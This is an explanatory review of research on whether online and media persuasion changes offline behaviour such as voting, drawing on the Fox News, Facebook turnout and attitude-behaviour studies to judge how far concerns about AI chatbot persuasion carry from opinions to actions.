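# Whether Online Persuasion Changes What People Do Offline, and What That Implies for AI Influence Threats

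## The question and how effects on action are measured

Online persuasion is the use of messages on a screen to influence what people think or do. It includes advertisements, posts, videos and, more recently, conversations with AI chatbots. Researchers, governments and industry leaders have warned that AI systems could do this on an enormous scale, and the harms people fear are mostly acts, such as votes, riots, attacks and payments to fraudsters. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) give the example of a malicious foreign actor whose personalised political content leads to civil unrest.

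Most of the evidence is about opinions. In a typical experiment, paid participants talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and then mark on a scale how far they agree with a political statement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes this research as "almost entirely limited" to attitudes. Warnings about AI influence therefore depend on how often a change in stated opinion leads to a change in behavior, which most of the experiments never measured. That rate could be lower or higher than people assume.

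An attitudinal effect is a change in what people say they think or favour. Researchers usually report it in points on the survey scale or in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. A behavioural effect is a change in what people do, usually reported in percentage points. For example, a rise in turnout from 20% to 22% is an effect of 2 percentage points.

Scholars disagree on whether to define persuasion in terms of mental states or behaviour. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) defines it as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state, and lists behaviour as a separate outcome that does not always follow. Economists tend to start from behaviour. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) defines a persuasive message as one whose sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This definition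 excludes bribes and coercion but doesn't require that anyone's beliefs change.

### From a screen to an act

Four steps lie between a message and an effect in the world. The message has to reach someone, and that person has to change their mind. They then have to decide to act, which requires time, money or risk that ticking a box does not. Finally, many people's actions have to add up to something large enough to matter, such as a different election result or a crowd in the same street at the same time.

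The first step is exposure, meaning whether and how often a person receives the message. It is easy to overlook because experimenters arrange it themselves. Chen and colleagues borrow the terms "receive" and "accept" from the political scientist John Zaller, and point out that research on AI has focused on whether people accept messages that researchers have already arranged for them to receive. Outside the laboratory, campaigns spend heavily just to get voters to look at their messages. Experience in public health has also shown the importance of exposure. According to *Exposure*, an article on health campaigns, the amount of exposure a campaign achieves predicts its success better than the quality of its messages does.

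A message loses people at each step between exposure and action, and these losses multiply. If it reaches 10% of 10,000 people, 5% of those change their minds, and 10% of those who change their minds act on it, the message has moved five people to act. Five extra votes per 10,000 people can decide a very close election, but a riot also requires something to bring together angry people who are scattered across a country.

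A message can also lead people to act without changing their minds. Someone who has disliked factory farming for years may never have signed a petition against it until a chatbot asks. This is mobilisation, which means getting someone who already agrees to act. Persuasion in the narrow sense means changing the mind of someone who did not agree. A questionnaire about opinions would show almost no effect on the person who signed the petition, but a large effect on a participant who starts to support the cause and then does nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues saw signs of this split in their experiments, where opinions changed mainly among non-supporters and behaviour mainly among people already sympathetic.

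### Comparing those who saw a message with those who did not

A survey that compares a channel's audience with other people cannot show how much the channel changed its viewers' beliefs, because people also choose channels that suit what they already think, as DellaVigna and Kaplan explain in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*. In a 2003 survey, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. This difference would mean that Fox News had convinced about 14% of the viewers who would otherwise have known better, but only if none of it came from viewers' choice of channel.

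Random assignment removes that problem because chance determines who gets the message. In a survey experiment, paid participants receive the message inside a questionnaire and answer questions immediately. Laboratory experiments are an older version of this method. In the early 1990s, Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar showed 1,716 people in southern California news clips, some with a 30-second political advertisement placed among them. The share who said they would vote for the sponsoring party rose from 53.0% to 56.8%. This result isolates the causal effect of one advertisement on stated intentions in a laboratory. But DellaVigna and Kaplan note that the effect may fade before polling day, the intention may not turn into a vote, and people may respond differently to an advertisement during a real campaign.

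A field experiment also randomises people, but in their ordinary surroundings. In 2005 Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave some households in a Virginia county a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, gave others the more conservative *Washington Times*, and gave a third group nothing. After the election for governor, the *Post* group was more likely than the group given nothing to report voting Democratic. The *Times* group was too, though less clearly. This was probably because both papers were reporting Republican scandals, in which case the effect came from the information rather than the slant. The trial measured votes in a real election, but it covered only 1,011 respondents in one county and relied on self-reported votes.

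Researchers cannot randomise the arrival of a television network or a social media platform across a country. They can instead use a natural experiment, in which an accident of history, geography or technology changed some people's exposure and not others'. The accidental factor is called the instrument, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) formally sets out the conditions it must meet. It must change exposure, be as good as random (unrelated to how people would have behaved anyway), affect the outcome only through exposure, and not stop anyone from watching who would have watched without it. Researchers can check the first condition directly in audience data. They rely on argument and indirect tests for the other three, which are the subject of most disputes about natural experiments.

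### Records are better than recollections

Even a well-designed study needs a good measure of the outcome, and the measures in use vary a lot. Some evaluators use a weak one, asking raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing much of a risk assessment of its o1 model on such ratings, since perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks actual persuasiveness. Measured change of opinion is better, followed in increasing order of strength by stated intentions, people's own reports of what they did, and independent records of what they did.

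What people say they did can differ considerably from what records show they did. In the audience survey behind one study of American television, 69.3% of respondents said they voted in presidential elections. According to official returns, turnout in the study's towns in 2000 was 56.0% of the voting-age population. Part of that gap probably comes from who answers surveys, but people are also known to overstate their voting. If they all overstated it equally, the error would largely cancel when researchers compared two groups. But a message about the duty to vote could make people more eager to *say* they voted, so self-reports would show an effect even if turnout hadn't changed.

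American election offices keep public files of who voted, and researchers can match these to the households in a trial without interviewing anyone. The files show whether a person voted but not for whom, so studies of party choice have to use surveys or results for whole towns. Payments are an even cleaner measure, because researchers can count donations instead of promises. When John List and David Lucking-Reiley sent out fundraising letters for a university centre, 3.7% of recipients gave if the letter mentioned little money already raised and 8.2% gave if it mentioned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues applied the same standard to petitions by counting only people who completed every step of signing. Police records of riots and attacks don't rely on people admitting what they did, but they are biased by what victims report and where officers look. A platform that makes incidents more visible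 could therefore raise the recorded number without raising the real one.

### The effect of being assigned and the effect of being reached

Most people a campaign targets never notice it. In 1998 Alan Gerber and Donald Green assigned voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive get-out-the-vote appeals before a congressional election. Turnout was 44.8% in the control group and 47.2% among voters assigned to a canvasser's visit, although canvassers spoke to only about 28% of those households.

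The difference of 2.4 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a message, whether or not it arrived. This average includes people who never opened the door. Comparing only those who opened the door with the control group would lose the benefit of randomisation, because people who are at home and willing to talk to a stranger may well be more likely to vote anyway.

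If the visits had no effect on households that the canvassers missed, the whole 2.4 points came from the roughly 28% of people they reached, and the average effect on those people was 2.4 / 0.279, or about 8.6 points. In general, dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure between the groups gives the average effect on the people whose exposure the assignment changed. These people are not always typical of everyone else.

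Dividing an estimated effect by the share of people who saw the message makes the estimate larger but no more certain. In an experiment with more than one and a half million Yahoo users, described by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, only 64% of the treatment group saw the retailer's advertisements. Purchases in the whole treatment group were 3% higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing by 0.64 raises the estimate to nearly 5%, which could just as easily be due to chance.

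Both numbers matter for judging a threat, and confusing them can easily lead to a wrong estimate. The effect on people reached measures how strong a message is, while the intention-to-treat effect is the average across everyone the campaign targeted, including people it never reached. In an AI persuasion experiment, nearly everyone in the treatment group has the conversation, so the two are almost equal. Predicting the result of a real campaign from such an experiment therefore requires adjusting for the share of targeted people who would never have the conversation.

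### The persuasion rate

Studies also differ in how many people there were left to move. Getting one more person in a hundred to vote is harder where 80% vote already than where 20% do. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in the published version of their survey, observe that estimates of persuasion are hard to compare across methods, outcomes and settings, and wherever they can they convert them into a persuasion rate. This is the share of people reached who changed their behaviour, among those who would not have acted anyway:

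f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the treatment group and C is the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group who take the action, and eT and eC are the shares who receive the message. y0 is the share who would act without the message, so 1 − y0 is the share left to convince. f is a proportion, and multiplying it by 100 gives a percentage.

The formula follows from assuming that the message moves the same fraction f of the people it reaches in each group who would not otherwise have acted. The share of a group that acts is then the share who would have acted anyway plus the share the message moved: y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's gives yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0), which can be solved for f. Researchers usually don't observe y0, so they use yC instead. This introduces little error when few people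 in the control group saw the message or when the effect is small.

In a hypothetical example, two towns have 1,000 adults each. In the first, 50% of adults see a campaign and 21% attend a rally. In the second, 10% see it and 20% attend. Dividing the difference in attendance (0.01) by the difference in exposure (0.40) gives 0.025. With y0 at about 0.20, dividing again by 1 − y0 (0.80) gives 0.031, a persuasion rate of about 3%. The campaign reached 400 more people in the first town. About 320 of them would have stayed home without it, and 10 of those 320 attended.

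The same one-point difference can come from a very persuasive message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by 1 point when only 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would have voted anyway. Then f is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%, which means the mailing persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

That example also shows how much the result depends on the exposure figure, which is often the worst-measured number in the calculation. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that includes its effect on donations, the persuasion rate for messages of blame is 0.94% under the exposure assumption that gives the lowest rate. If the messages reached only a tenth as many people, the same donations would imply a rate of about 9.45%.

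### A real case: Fox News and the election of 2000

The persuasion rate comes from DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007). The Fox News Channel launched in October 1996, and by 2000 it was available on cable in about 20% of the towns with cable in the study's 28 US states. DellaVigna and Kaplan collected voting data for 9,256 towns and tested whether the Republican share of the presidential vote grew more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had gained the channel than in towns that hadn't.

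Their instrument was the cable line-up. Cable companies were mostly local monopolies with room for a limited number of channels, and whether a town got Fox News depended a good deal on whether and when its company had signed a deal with Murdoch. AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%. Neighbouring towns with similar voters could therefore differ in whether they got Fox News.

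The worry with such a design is that the channel went to places already drifting to the right. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that, after accounting for differences in geography and cable systems, neither the 1996 vote nor earlier voting trends predicted where it would appear. They also ran placebo tests for earlier swings, which would have pointed to another cause. Towns that had Fox News in 2000 had not swung Republican between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel existed.

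The channel raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that carried it. This is in effect an intention-to-treat estimate, because it measures the effect of making the channel available, and most people in those towns did not watch. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan used two measures of the audience. The looser one counts anyone who recalled watching in the past week, which was about 8.9% of people in towns without the channel on cable (some had satellite dishes) and 21.7% in towns with it. The stricter one counts only people whose viewing diaries show at least one full half-hour, and gives an audience less than a third as large. The smaller the audience, the more persuasive each hour of television must have been to produce the same votes.

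| Towns compared within the same | Effect on Republican vote share | Persuasion rate, looser audience measure | Persuasion rate, stricter audience measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 0.42 points | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| County | 0.69 points | 8.3% | 28.3% |

So the same election returns are consistent with Fox News having won over one in thirty of its non-Republican viewers, or more than one in four. In their literature survey, DellaVigna and Gentzkow give only the 11.6% figure for Fox News and conclude that partisan news has a fairly consistent persuasion rate of 10 to 20%. Fox News would have fallen well outside that range if they had used the looser measure for the same comparison.

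The basic finding has held up, though an earlier draft of the same paper had reported no effect. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used a different source of chance variation, Fox News's channel number in the local cable line-up, which affects how much people watch and has no apparent link to the demographics that predict voting. They estimated that watching 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among people who watched because of the channel's position. The published version also confirmed the rough size of the 2000 effect with new data and found that the effect had grown by 2008.

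The study also illustrates the fourth step. Because only about a third of households could get the channel, it shifted the national vote by between 0.15 and 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 200,000 votes. An effect that small would have gone unnoticed in most years, but DellaVigna and Kaplan think it was probably enough to decide the presidency in 2000.

The vote totals alone don't show whether Fox News persuaded people or mobilised them. DellaVigna and Kaplan later estimated the two effects separately. When towns are compared within counties, the number of votes cast rose by 1.78% where Fox News was available. If all the new voters chose the Republicans, mobilisation explains the entire Republican gain, and the estimated persuasion rate among Democrats is slightly below zero. If only 56% did, in line with the make-up of the audience, the rate is 11.5%. When towns are compared within congressional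 districts instead, the rise in turnout is small enough to be due to chance, and most of the gain looks like conversion. The term "persuasion rate" can therefore mislead, because the standard formula counts mobilised supporters as well as converts.

### How far to trust the rate

A more technical problem is that the first part of the formula describes people whose exposure the instrument changed, while the second part, 1 / (1 − y0), uses a baseline for the whole population. If the people who take up a free newspaper differ politically from everybody else, the product of the two parts is not the persuasion rate of either group. Jun and Lee showed that this problem arises in general, and the published abstract of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* adds that the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

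They demonstrated it on the *Washington Post* trial, this time counting anyone who read a newspaper several times a week as exposed. The free subscription raised that share by only about 6 percentage points and reported Democratic voting by about 5. Dividing the second figure by the first, then adjusting for people who would have voted Democratic anyway, gives an impossible persuasion rate of 110%. Their corrected estimate for the people whose reading the subscription changed was 81%, with an 80% confidence interval of 12% to 100%. For the population as a whole, they could only narrow the rate to between 7% and 63%.

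Jun and Lee recommend always reporting a lower bound that needs no exposure data, (yT − yC) / (1 − yC), which holds as long as the message never discourages anyone from acting. The bound is 4.3% for canvassing in New Haven, where the conventional persuasion rate is 15.6%, and 1.25% for the invented rally, where the conventional rate is 3%. The persuasion rate is still the handiest way to compare a canvasser with a television channel, but a rate that comes from a tiny difference in exposure deserves little weight.

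### The effect of a platform and the effect of a message

Fox News was round-the-clock programming over as much as four years, not a single message, and DellaVigna and Kaplan say they cannot tell whether voters were moved by its slant or by its choice of topics that favour Republicans, such as national security. This difficulty is more serious in studies of access to a whole medium.

The arrival of television in America is the clearest case of the formula producing a persuasion rate for an effect that nobody was trying to cause. Matthew Gentzkow compared similar counties that got television earlier or later in the 1950s, and found that it lowered turnout in congressional elections by 2 percentage points per decade. The formula converts this to a persuasion rate of 4.3%, but no broadcaster was urging people not to vote. Viewers had given up their local newspapers and knew less about local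 politics. Turnout fell much less in presidential elections, which television covered well.

Access to a social media platform has several effects at once. Users see content from thousands of senders, find people who share their grievances, can agree on a time and place to gather, and have less time for whatever they did before. A natural experiment that compares towns with more and less access measures the combined effect. If protests increase, the reason may be that people who were already angry learned that others would turn up. In that case, the platform changed their behavior without any message changing their minds.

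An AI system that writes convincing posts supplies content, but it supplies contacts and a meeting place only if somebody builds them in. The effect of a whole platform is therefore a poor estimate of what one persuader could achieve on it. It isn't a safe upper bound either, because the platform's parts can offset each other, as when entertainment crowds out news. To isolate the effect of a message, researchers have to randomise who receives it among people who already have the platform. But if such a trial sends an appeal to people who don't know one another, it won't show what happens when the same appeal reaches a whole group of friends on the same evening.

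## Why changed opinions often do not become actions

The sociologist Richard LaPiere doubted an assumption that most psychologists held for decades, that people act on their attitudes. He travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant they visited served them courteously. When he later wrote to ask each one whether it would accept Chinese guests, almost all that replied said no. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) traces the long dispute that followed his 1934 article.

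One weakness of LaPiere's study is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. But researchers found a similar pattern in 2012. Bed and breakfasts declined or ignored emailed requests for a honeymoon stay more often when the writer appeared to be a man with a male partner. When the researchers telephoned a different sample of establishments, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation.

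By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared stated attitudes with observed behaviour, and most found little connection between the two. In a 1937 study, students' attitudes to cheating had almost no correlation with how much they cheated when they marked their own tests. In a famous 1969 review, Allan Wicker wrote that such correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 1 would mean that attitudes predict behaviour perfectly, but at .30 they account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour (0.30 squared). Wicker saw little evidence that people have stable attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do.

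### Matching the attitude to the act

In the most influential reply, *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued that researchers had been comparing attitudes with acts that did not match them. An attitude and an act each have a target, an action, a context and a time, and they found strong relations between the two only when at least the target and the action matched. For example, someone's opinion of climate policy is a poor guide to whether they will join a march in Leeds on Saturday, compared with their opinion of joining that march.

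In two older studies, attitudes to a specific act predicted behaviour better than general attitudes did. General attitudes to the church had a median correlation of only .19 with acts such as attending services and giving money, while attitudes to using birth control had a median correlation of .68 with using it. Two people who feel equally warm towards a church can express it differently, one by donating and the other by organising a picnic, so no single act reflects the attitude well.

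Attitudes also predict actions better when researchers measure several acts together. In a study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, students gave their views on a proposed graduation exam and then had the chance to sign a petition against it, volunteer for the campaign and pledge hours of help. Their attitudes correlated at .34 to .43 with the separate acts and at .60 with a combined measure. Among the third of students with the most at stake personally, the correlation with the combined measure was .82.

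Attitudes also predict behaviour better when they come from first-hand experience. In one experiment, people rated their interest in different types of puzzle and later chose which to play. Ratings and choices had correlations above .5 among people who had tried the puzzles, and about .2 among those who had only seen descriptions and solved examples. An opinion picked up in a ten-minute chatbot conversation is usually second-hand. It is also new, and can guide behaviour only if it lasts until the person has a chance to act.

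Ajzen and Fishbein's argument explains many of the near-zero results, but attitudes still don't predict behaviour strongly. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) combined 426 tests that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. Most measured attitudes toward the behaviour itself, as Ajzen and Fishbein recommended, and the average correlation was .30, the figure Wicker had said was rarely exceeded. Many persuasion experiments measure something broader, such as support for a policy, so their results should predict any single act even less well.

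### The theory of planned behaviour

Ajzen later developed the theory of planned behaviour, which places an intention between the attitude and the act. The intention depends on whether the person expects the behaviour to be good or bad (their attitude), whether they think people who matter to them would want them to do it (the subjective norm), and how far they believe they are able to do it (perceived behavioural control). The intention then leads to the act if they actually have the time, money and opportunity.

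Suppose a chatbot convinces a woman that a planned motorway is a bad idea. To join a protest against it, she must also think that protesting is worthwhile, expect her friends to approve (or not care whether they do), and be able to get there. The chatbot's argument against the motorway may not have addressed any of these conditions.

The correlations fit this chain fairly well. In Conner and Norman's figures, attitudes correlate at .51 with intentions, and intentions correlate at .42 with later behaviour. With intentions held constant, the link between attitudes and behaviour falls from .30 to .12. But much of the predictive power comes from people carrying on as before. In studies that took account of past behaviour, intentions correlated at only .22 with later behaviour, and attitudes at .14.

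### Experiments that changed intentions

Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well intentions predict behaviour doesn't show how much changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. Measuring that effect takes an experiment. Webb and Sheeran's (2006) meta-analysis, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled the results of 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

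The results for exercise were weaker. Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, searched 1,033 records and found 11 experiments that met similar criteria. Intentions rose by 0.45 SD but behaviour by only 0.15 SD, which they thought might be too little to matter in practice. Another meta-analysis, *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, compared people's intentions with whether they met public health guidelines for exercise. It found a gap of 48%, due to people who intended to exercise but did not.

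Other reviews found that more of the change carried over into behaviour. Conner and Norman describe a review of 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, in which intentions rose by 0.64 SD and behaviour by 0.41 SD. They also describe a review of 87 treatments that had changed attitudes, in which attitudes changed by 0.47 SD on average and behaviour by 0.38 SD. Across the four reviews, behaviour changed between a third and four-fifths as much as intentions or attitudes did.

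Applying those fractions directly to a political chatbot would be a mistake. The reviews included only experiments that found a statistically significant change in intentions or attitudes. That filter tends to select overestimates of the change, which makes the conversion into behaviour look weaker than it was. But some treatments probably did more than change intentions, for example by making people more confident that they could act, and this makes the conversion look stronger than it was.

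Some evidence on the size of that second bias comes from 15 further experiments that Webb and Sheeran found, in which intentions hardly moved (0.07 SD) but behaviour still changed by 0.20 SD. If the treatments in the main group would also have changed behaviour by 0.20 SD with so little movement in intentions, then their additional 0.59 SD of intention change produced only 0.16 SD of behaviour change, a bit more than a quarter as much. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

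### Easy acts and hard acts

The psychologist Donald Campbell had suggested in 1963 that much of the apparent inconsistency was really a difference in difficulty. Refusing Chinese guests by letter was easy, but turning away a polite couple at the front desk was awkward, so a moderately prejudiced innkeeper would do the first and not the second. Real inconsistency would be welcoming the couple by letter and then refusing them in person. LaPiere can have seen hardly any of this, because hardly anyone refused the couple in person.

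In a simple model of persuasion, people's willingness to act for a cause follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each act has a threshold, and people do it if their willingness is above that threshold. Suppose a message raises everyone's willingness by 0.2 standard deviations.

| Act | Height of the bar | Share who act before | Share who act after | Extra people per million | Relative increase |
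|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Average willingness | 50% | 57.9% | about 79,000 | 16% |
| Hard | 2 SD above average | 2.3% | 3.6% | about 13,000 | 58% |
| Very hard | 4 SD above average | 3.2 per 100,000 | 7.2 per 100,000 | about 41 | 128% |

As the act gets harder, a small push leads fewer additional people to do it, but the percentage increase is larger. A bell curve thins out very quickly at its edge, so at the highest bar, the push moves more people over than were already above it. An extra 41 people in a million would rarely matter in an election, but if the act were a violent attack, they would more than double the number of attackers.

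The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and the last row depends heavily on the assumptions. A message may not move everyone equally. If it moved only people of below-average willingness by 0.2 SD, nobody new would do the hard act or the very hard one. Willingness may also not be normally distributed at the extremes. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one in the middle but has more people at the extremes. If willingness were logistic, a message that moved everyone by 0.2 SD would increase the number of people doing the very hard act by 44% instead of 128%, from about 71 to 101 per 100,000. No opinion survey is large enough to show which distribution is right that far out.

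In the model, the same kind of willingness also underlies every act, but someone who would give up every weekend for a cause may never consider violence. The model represents people as acting alone, but how willing someone must be to join a protest depends partly on how many others turn up.

The difficulty of an act also affects how to interpret Wicker's low correlations. In the model, willingness completely determines who acts, and nobody is inconsistent. Yet the correlation between willingness and action is about .80 for the easy act, .36 for the hard one and .02 for the very hard one, because nearly everyone, willing or not, fails to do a rare act. Attitudes can therefore matter a great deal even when the correlation is near zero. A meta-analysis of 466 results also found lower correlations for more difficult behaviours. Ajzen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because complicated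 acts depend on resources and other people's help.

The same act can also be harder for some people than for others. Conner and Norman note that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because they have less time and money to act on their intentions.

### Whether surveys pick the right messages

Even if a survey is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, it might still identify the best message. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) collected studies that explicitly paired a laboratory experiment with a field experiment. Only 12 pairs qualified out of about 80 papers. Some were loose matches, such as one that tested the effect of competition on students solving computer mazes and on children running races in a playground. Even so, treatments with larger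 effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The later *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)* leaves that figure unchanged but lowers a related one from 0.80 to 0.73.

This is only limited evidence that opinion surveys predict behavior, because in most of the pairs the laboratory study also measured something people did, such as taking a bribe or contributing money. A rank correlation also compares the order of the effects, not their size. Researchers choose which comparisons to run and publish, and this selection can raise the correlation. Coppock and Green give an invented example in which leaving out two of eight pairs of results raises it from 0.14 to 0.76. The psychologist Greg Mitchell had already compared laboratory and field results in 217 cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the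 Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, he found high agreement overall, but it varied widely between fields and was by far the highest in workplace research.

In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) tested this more directly by comparing effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within the same 317 studies. The studies covered 22 ways in which one version of a message can differ from another. O'Keefe found the relative effectiveness of messages "strikingly similar" across the three outcomes, so on average, a type of message that does better on attitudes also does better on behaviour.

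An average over hundreds of studies can mislead in a particular case, as Silvia Saccardo, Hengchen Dai and colleagues found when they tested text messages about a new COVID-19 booster in 2022. They used vaccination records to measure uptake among 314,824 patients of a Californian health system. Of the patients who got no message, 12.4% had the booster within four weeks. The texts raised this by 1.1 percentage points on average.

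Some of the texts also gave information about the booster or complimented patients on their earlier vaccinations. In an online experiment with 1,774 adults, these additions raised people's stated intention to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a plain message. Among the patients, the additions made no detectable difference to vaccination, although the trial was large enough to detect quite a small one. In the bell-curve model, an extra 0.1 standard deviations of willingness would have raised uptake from 13% to about 15%.

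Experts were no better at predicting which messages would work. Of 40 people at behavioural science conferences, 85% expected a message that suggested getting a flu shot at the same time to do best in another of the trials, but those messages did no better than a simple reminder. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action* quotes the team's conclusion that neither the online favourites nor the experts' choices worked in the field. Telling patients to "claim" their dose, which had worked in an earlier field trial, did appear to help again.

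The online participants and the patients were different people, and the online participants answered immediately after reading. The patients had all been vaccinated before, and many had received repeated messages about it. More information may have added little for them, while forgetting and inconvenience were still obstacles.

### Action without a change of opinion

A reminder can lead people to act without changing what they think. An opinion survey would miss this effect, whereas it would exaggerate the effect of a message that changes people's opinions more than their actions.

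The effect of a nudge, which is a small prompt or change in how people face a choice, depends on how motivated they are to begin with. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analyses 123 randomised trials of nudges and identifies baseline motivation as one reason why results vary so much. Another is substitution, where people respond to the prompt instead of doing the same thing by another route. If a text leads patients to book at one clinic when they would otherwise have been vaccinated at a pharmacy, the clinic's records show an increase even though no more people have been vaccinated.

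The best-studied way to turn existing intentions into action is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. For example, someone who intends to vote might plan, "If I finish work on Tuesday, then I will walk to the polling station before going home." The plan ties voting to a moment the person will notice, so they don't have to remember it or decide again when the time comes.

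*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found that planning when, where and how to act improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 SD. That figure is near the top of the range in a much larger review, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024), which covered 642 tests and found effects of 0.27 to 0.66 SD, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when the plan used the if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal.

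A chatbot could easily help someone make a plan like this, but the plan would do little for a person who didn't want to act. Arguments about an issue and help with acting on it may therefore work on different people. This could partly explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effects on opinions and its effects on petition signing.

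## Effects on voting

Researchers have used American voter files to measure how online messages affect turnout among millions of people. The evidence on party choice, which the files do not record, is weaker.

### Facebook's election-day message

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) studied every adult American who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. They randomly assigned these users to three groups. About 60 million saw a box at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. A second group of 611,044 users saw the same box without the pictures of friends, and a control group of 613,096 saw no box.

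The researchers then matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. They did this in groups, using a method described in *Yahtzee* that kept individual users anonymous.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' faces than in the control group. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.72. Users who saw the box without faces voted at the same rate as the control group. That estimate is less precise, with an interval of about 0.55 points either side of zero, so information alone could still have had a small effect.

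Among users who saw the faces, 20.04% clicked "I Voted", compared with 17.96% of those who saw the plain box. This difference of 2.08 points is more than five times the gain in actual votes. A study that relied on the button would have overstated the effect on turnout, because most of the extra clicks came from people who would have voted anyway or who didn't vote.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. This estimate is cautious because they assumed the message had no effect on registered users whose names or birth dates they could not match to a voting record. If all 60 million recipients had responded like the matched users, the total would have been about 234,000.

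Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when heavy campaigning left fewer people to mobilise. In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues tested the banner at the top of the page separately from posts in the feed that told users a friend had voted. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% for those assigned to both and 73.91% for those assigned to neither. This difference of 0.17 percentage points could be due to chance (95% interval −0.05 to 0.40). Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raises the estimate to 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44).

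The 2012 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never opened Facebook that day. The researchers could not drop those people, because the banner group had received phone notifications, which brought some of them to the site. Dividing the effect by the share who logged in gives about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 result. The two experiments are good evidence that a single message from a platform can raise turnout by a few tenths of a point.

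### Whether voting spreads between friends

Bond and colleagues' total for 2010 was much larger, at 340,000 votes, because they included 280,000 from recipients' friends. Users were randomly assigned to see the message or not, so the researchers could compare the friends of people who saw it with the friends of people who did not. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and counted roughly the top fifth as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends.

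Each close friend who saw the message raised a user's probability of voting by 0.224 percentage points. The researchers repeatedly reshuffled the treatment assignments on the same network of friends to see what chance alone would produce. In 95% of these simulations, the estimate fell between −0.181 and 0.174. Friends who interacted less with the user had no detectable effect on whether the user voted.

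The estimated effect on recipients' friends is less certain than the direct effect. It falls only slightly outside the range expected by chance, and nearly all the users' friends had seen the message, which left few for comparison. It is also surprisingly large, since the message raised recipients' turnout by 0.39 percentage points and supposedly raised that of each of their ten close friends by more than half as much.

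An effect that strong has some precedent. *Social networks and voter turnout* describes a trial in which canvassers spoke to one person in households with two registered voters, and 60% of the effect on turnout passed to the other person. But people probably have less influence on each of ten Facebook friends than on a housemate. Part of the explanation could be that the Facebook message led people who were already going to vote to talk about the election, which could affect their friends' turnout without changing their own.

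The banner had a smaller effect through friends in the 2012 experiment, raising a user's turnout by about 0.10 percentage points for each close friend who saw it. Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of closeness, which gave the average user about five close friends. They estimated that the banner produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends, so the ratio of indirect to direct votes was two, down from more than four in the earlier experiment. Posts in the feed had no detectable effect on friends.

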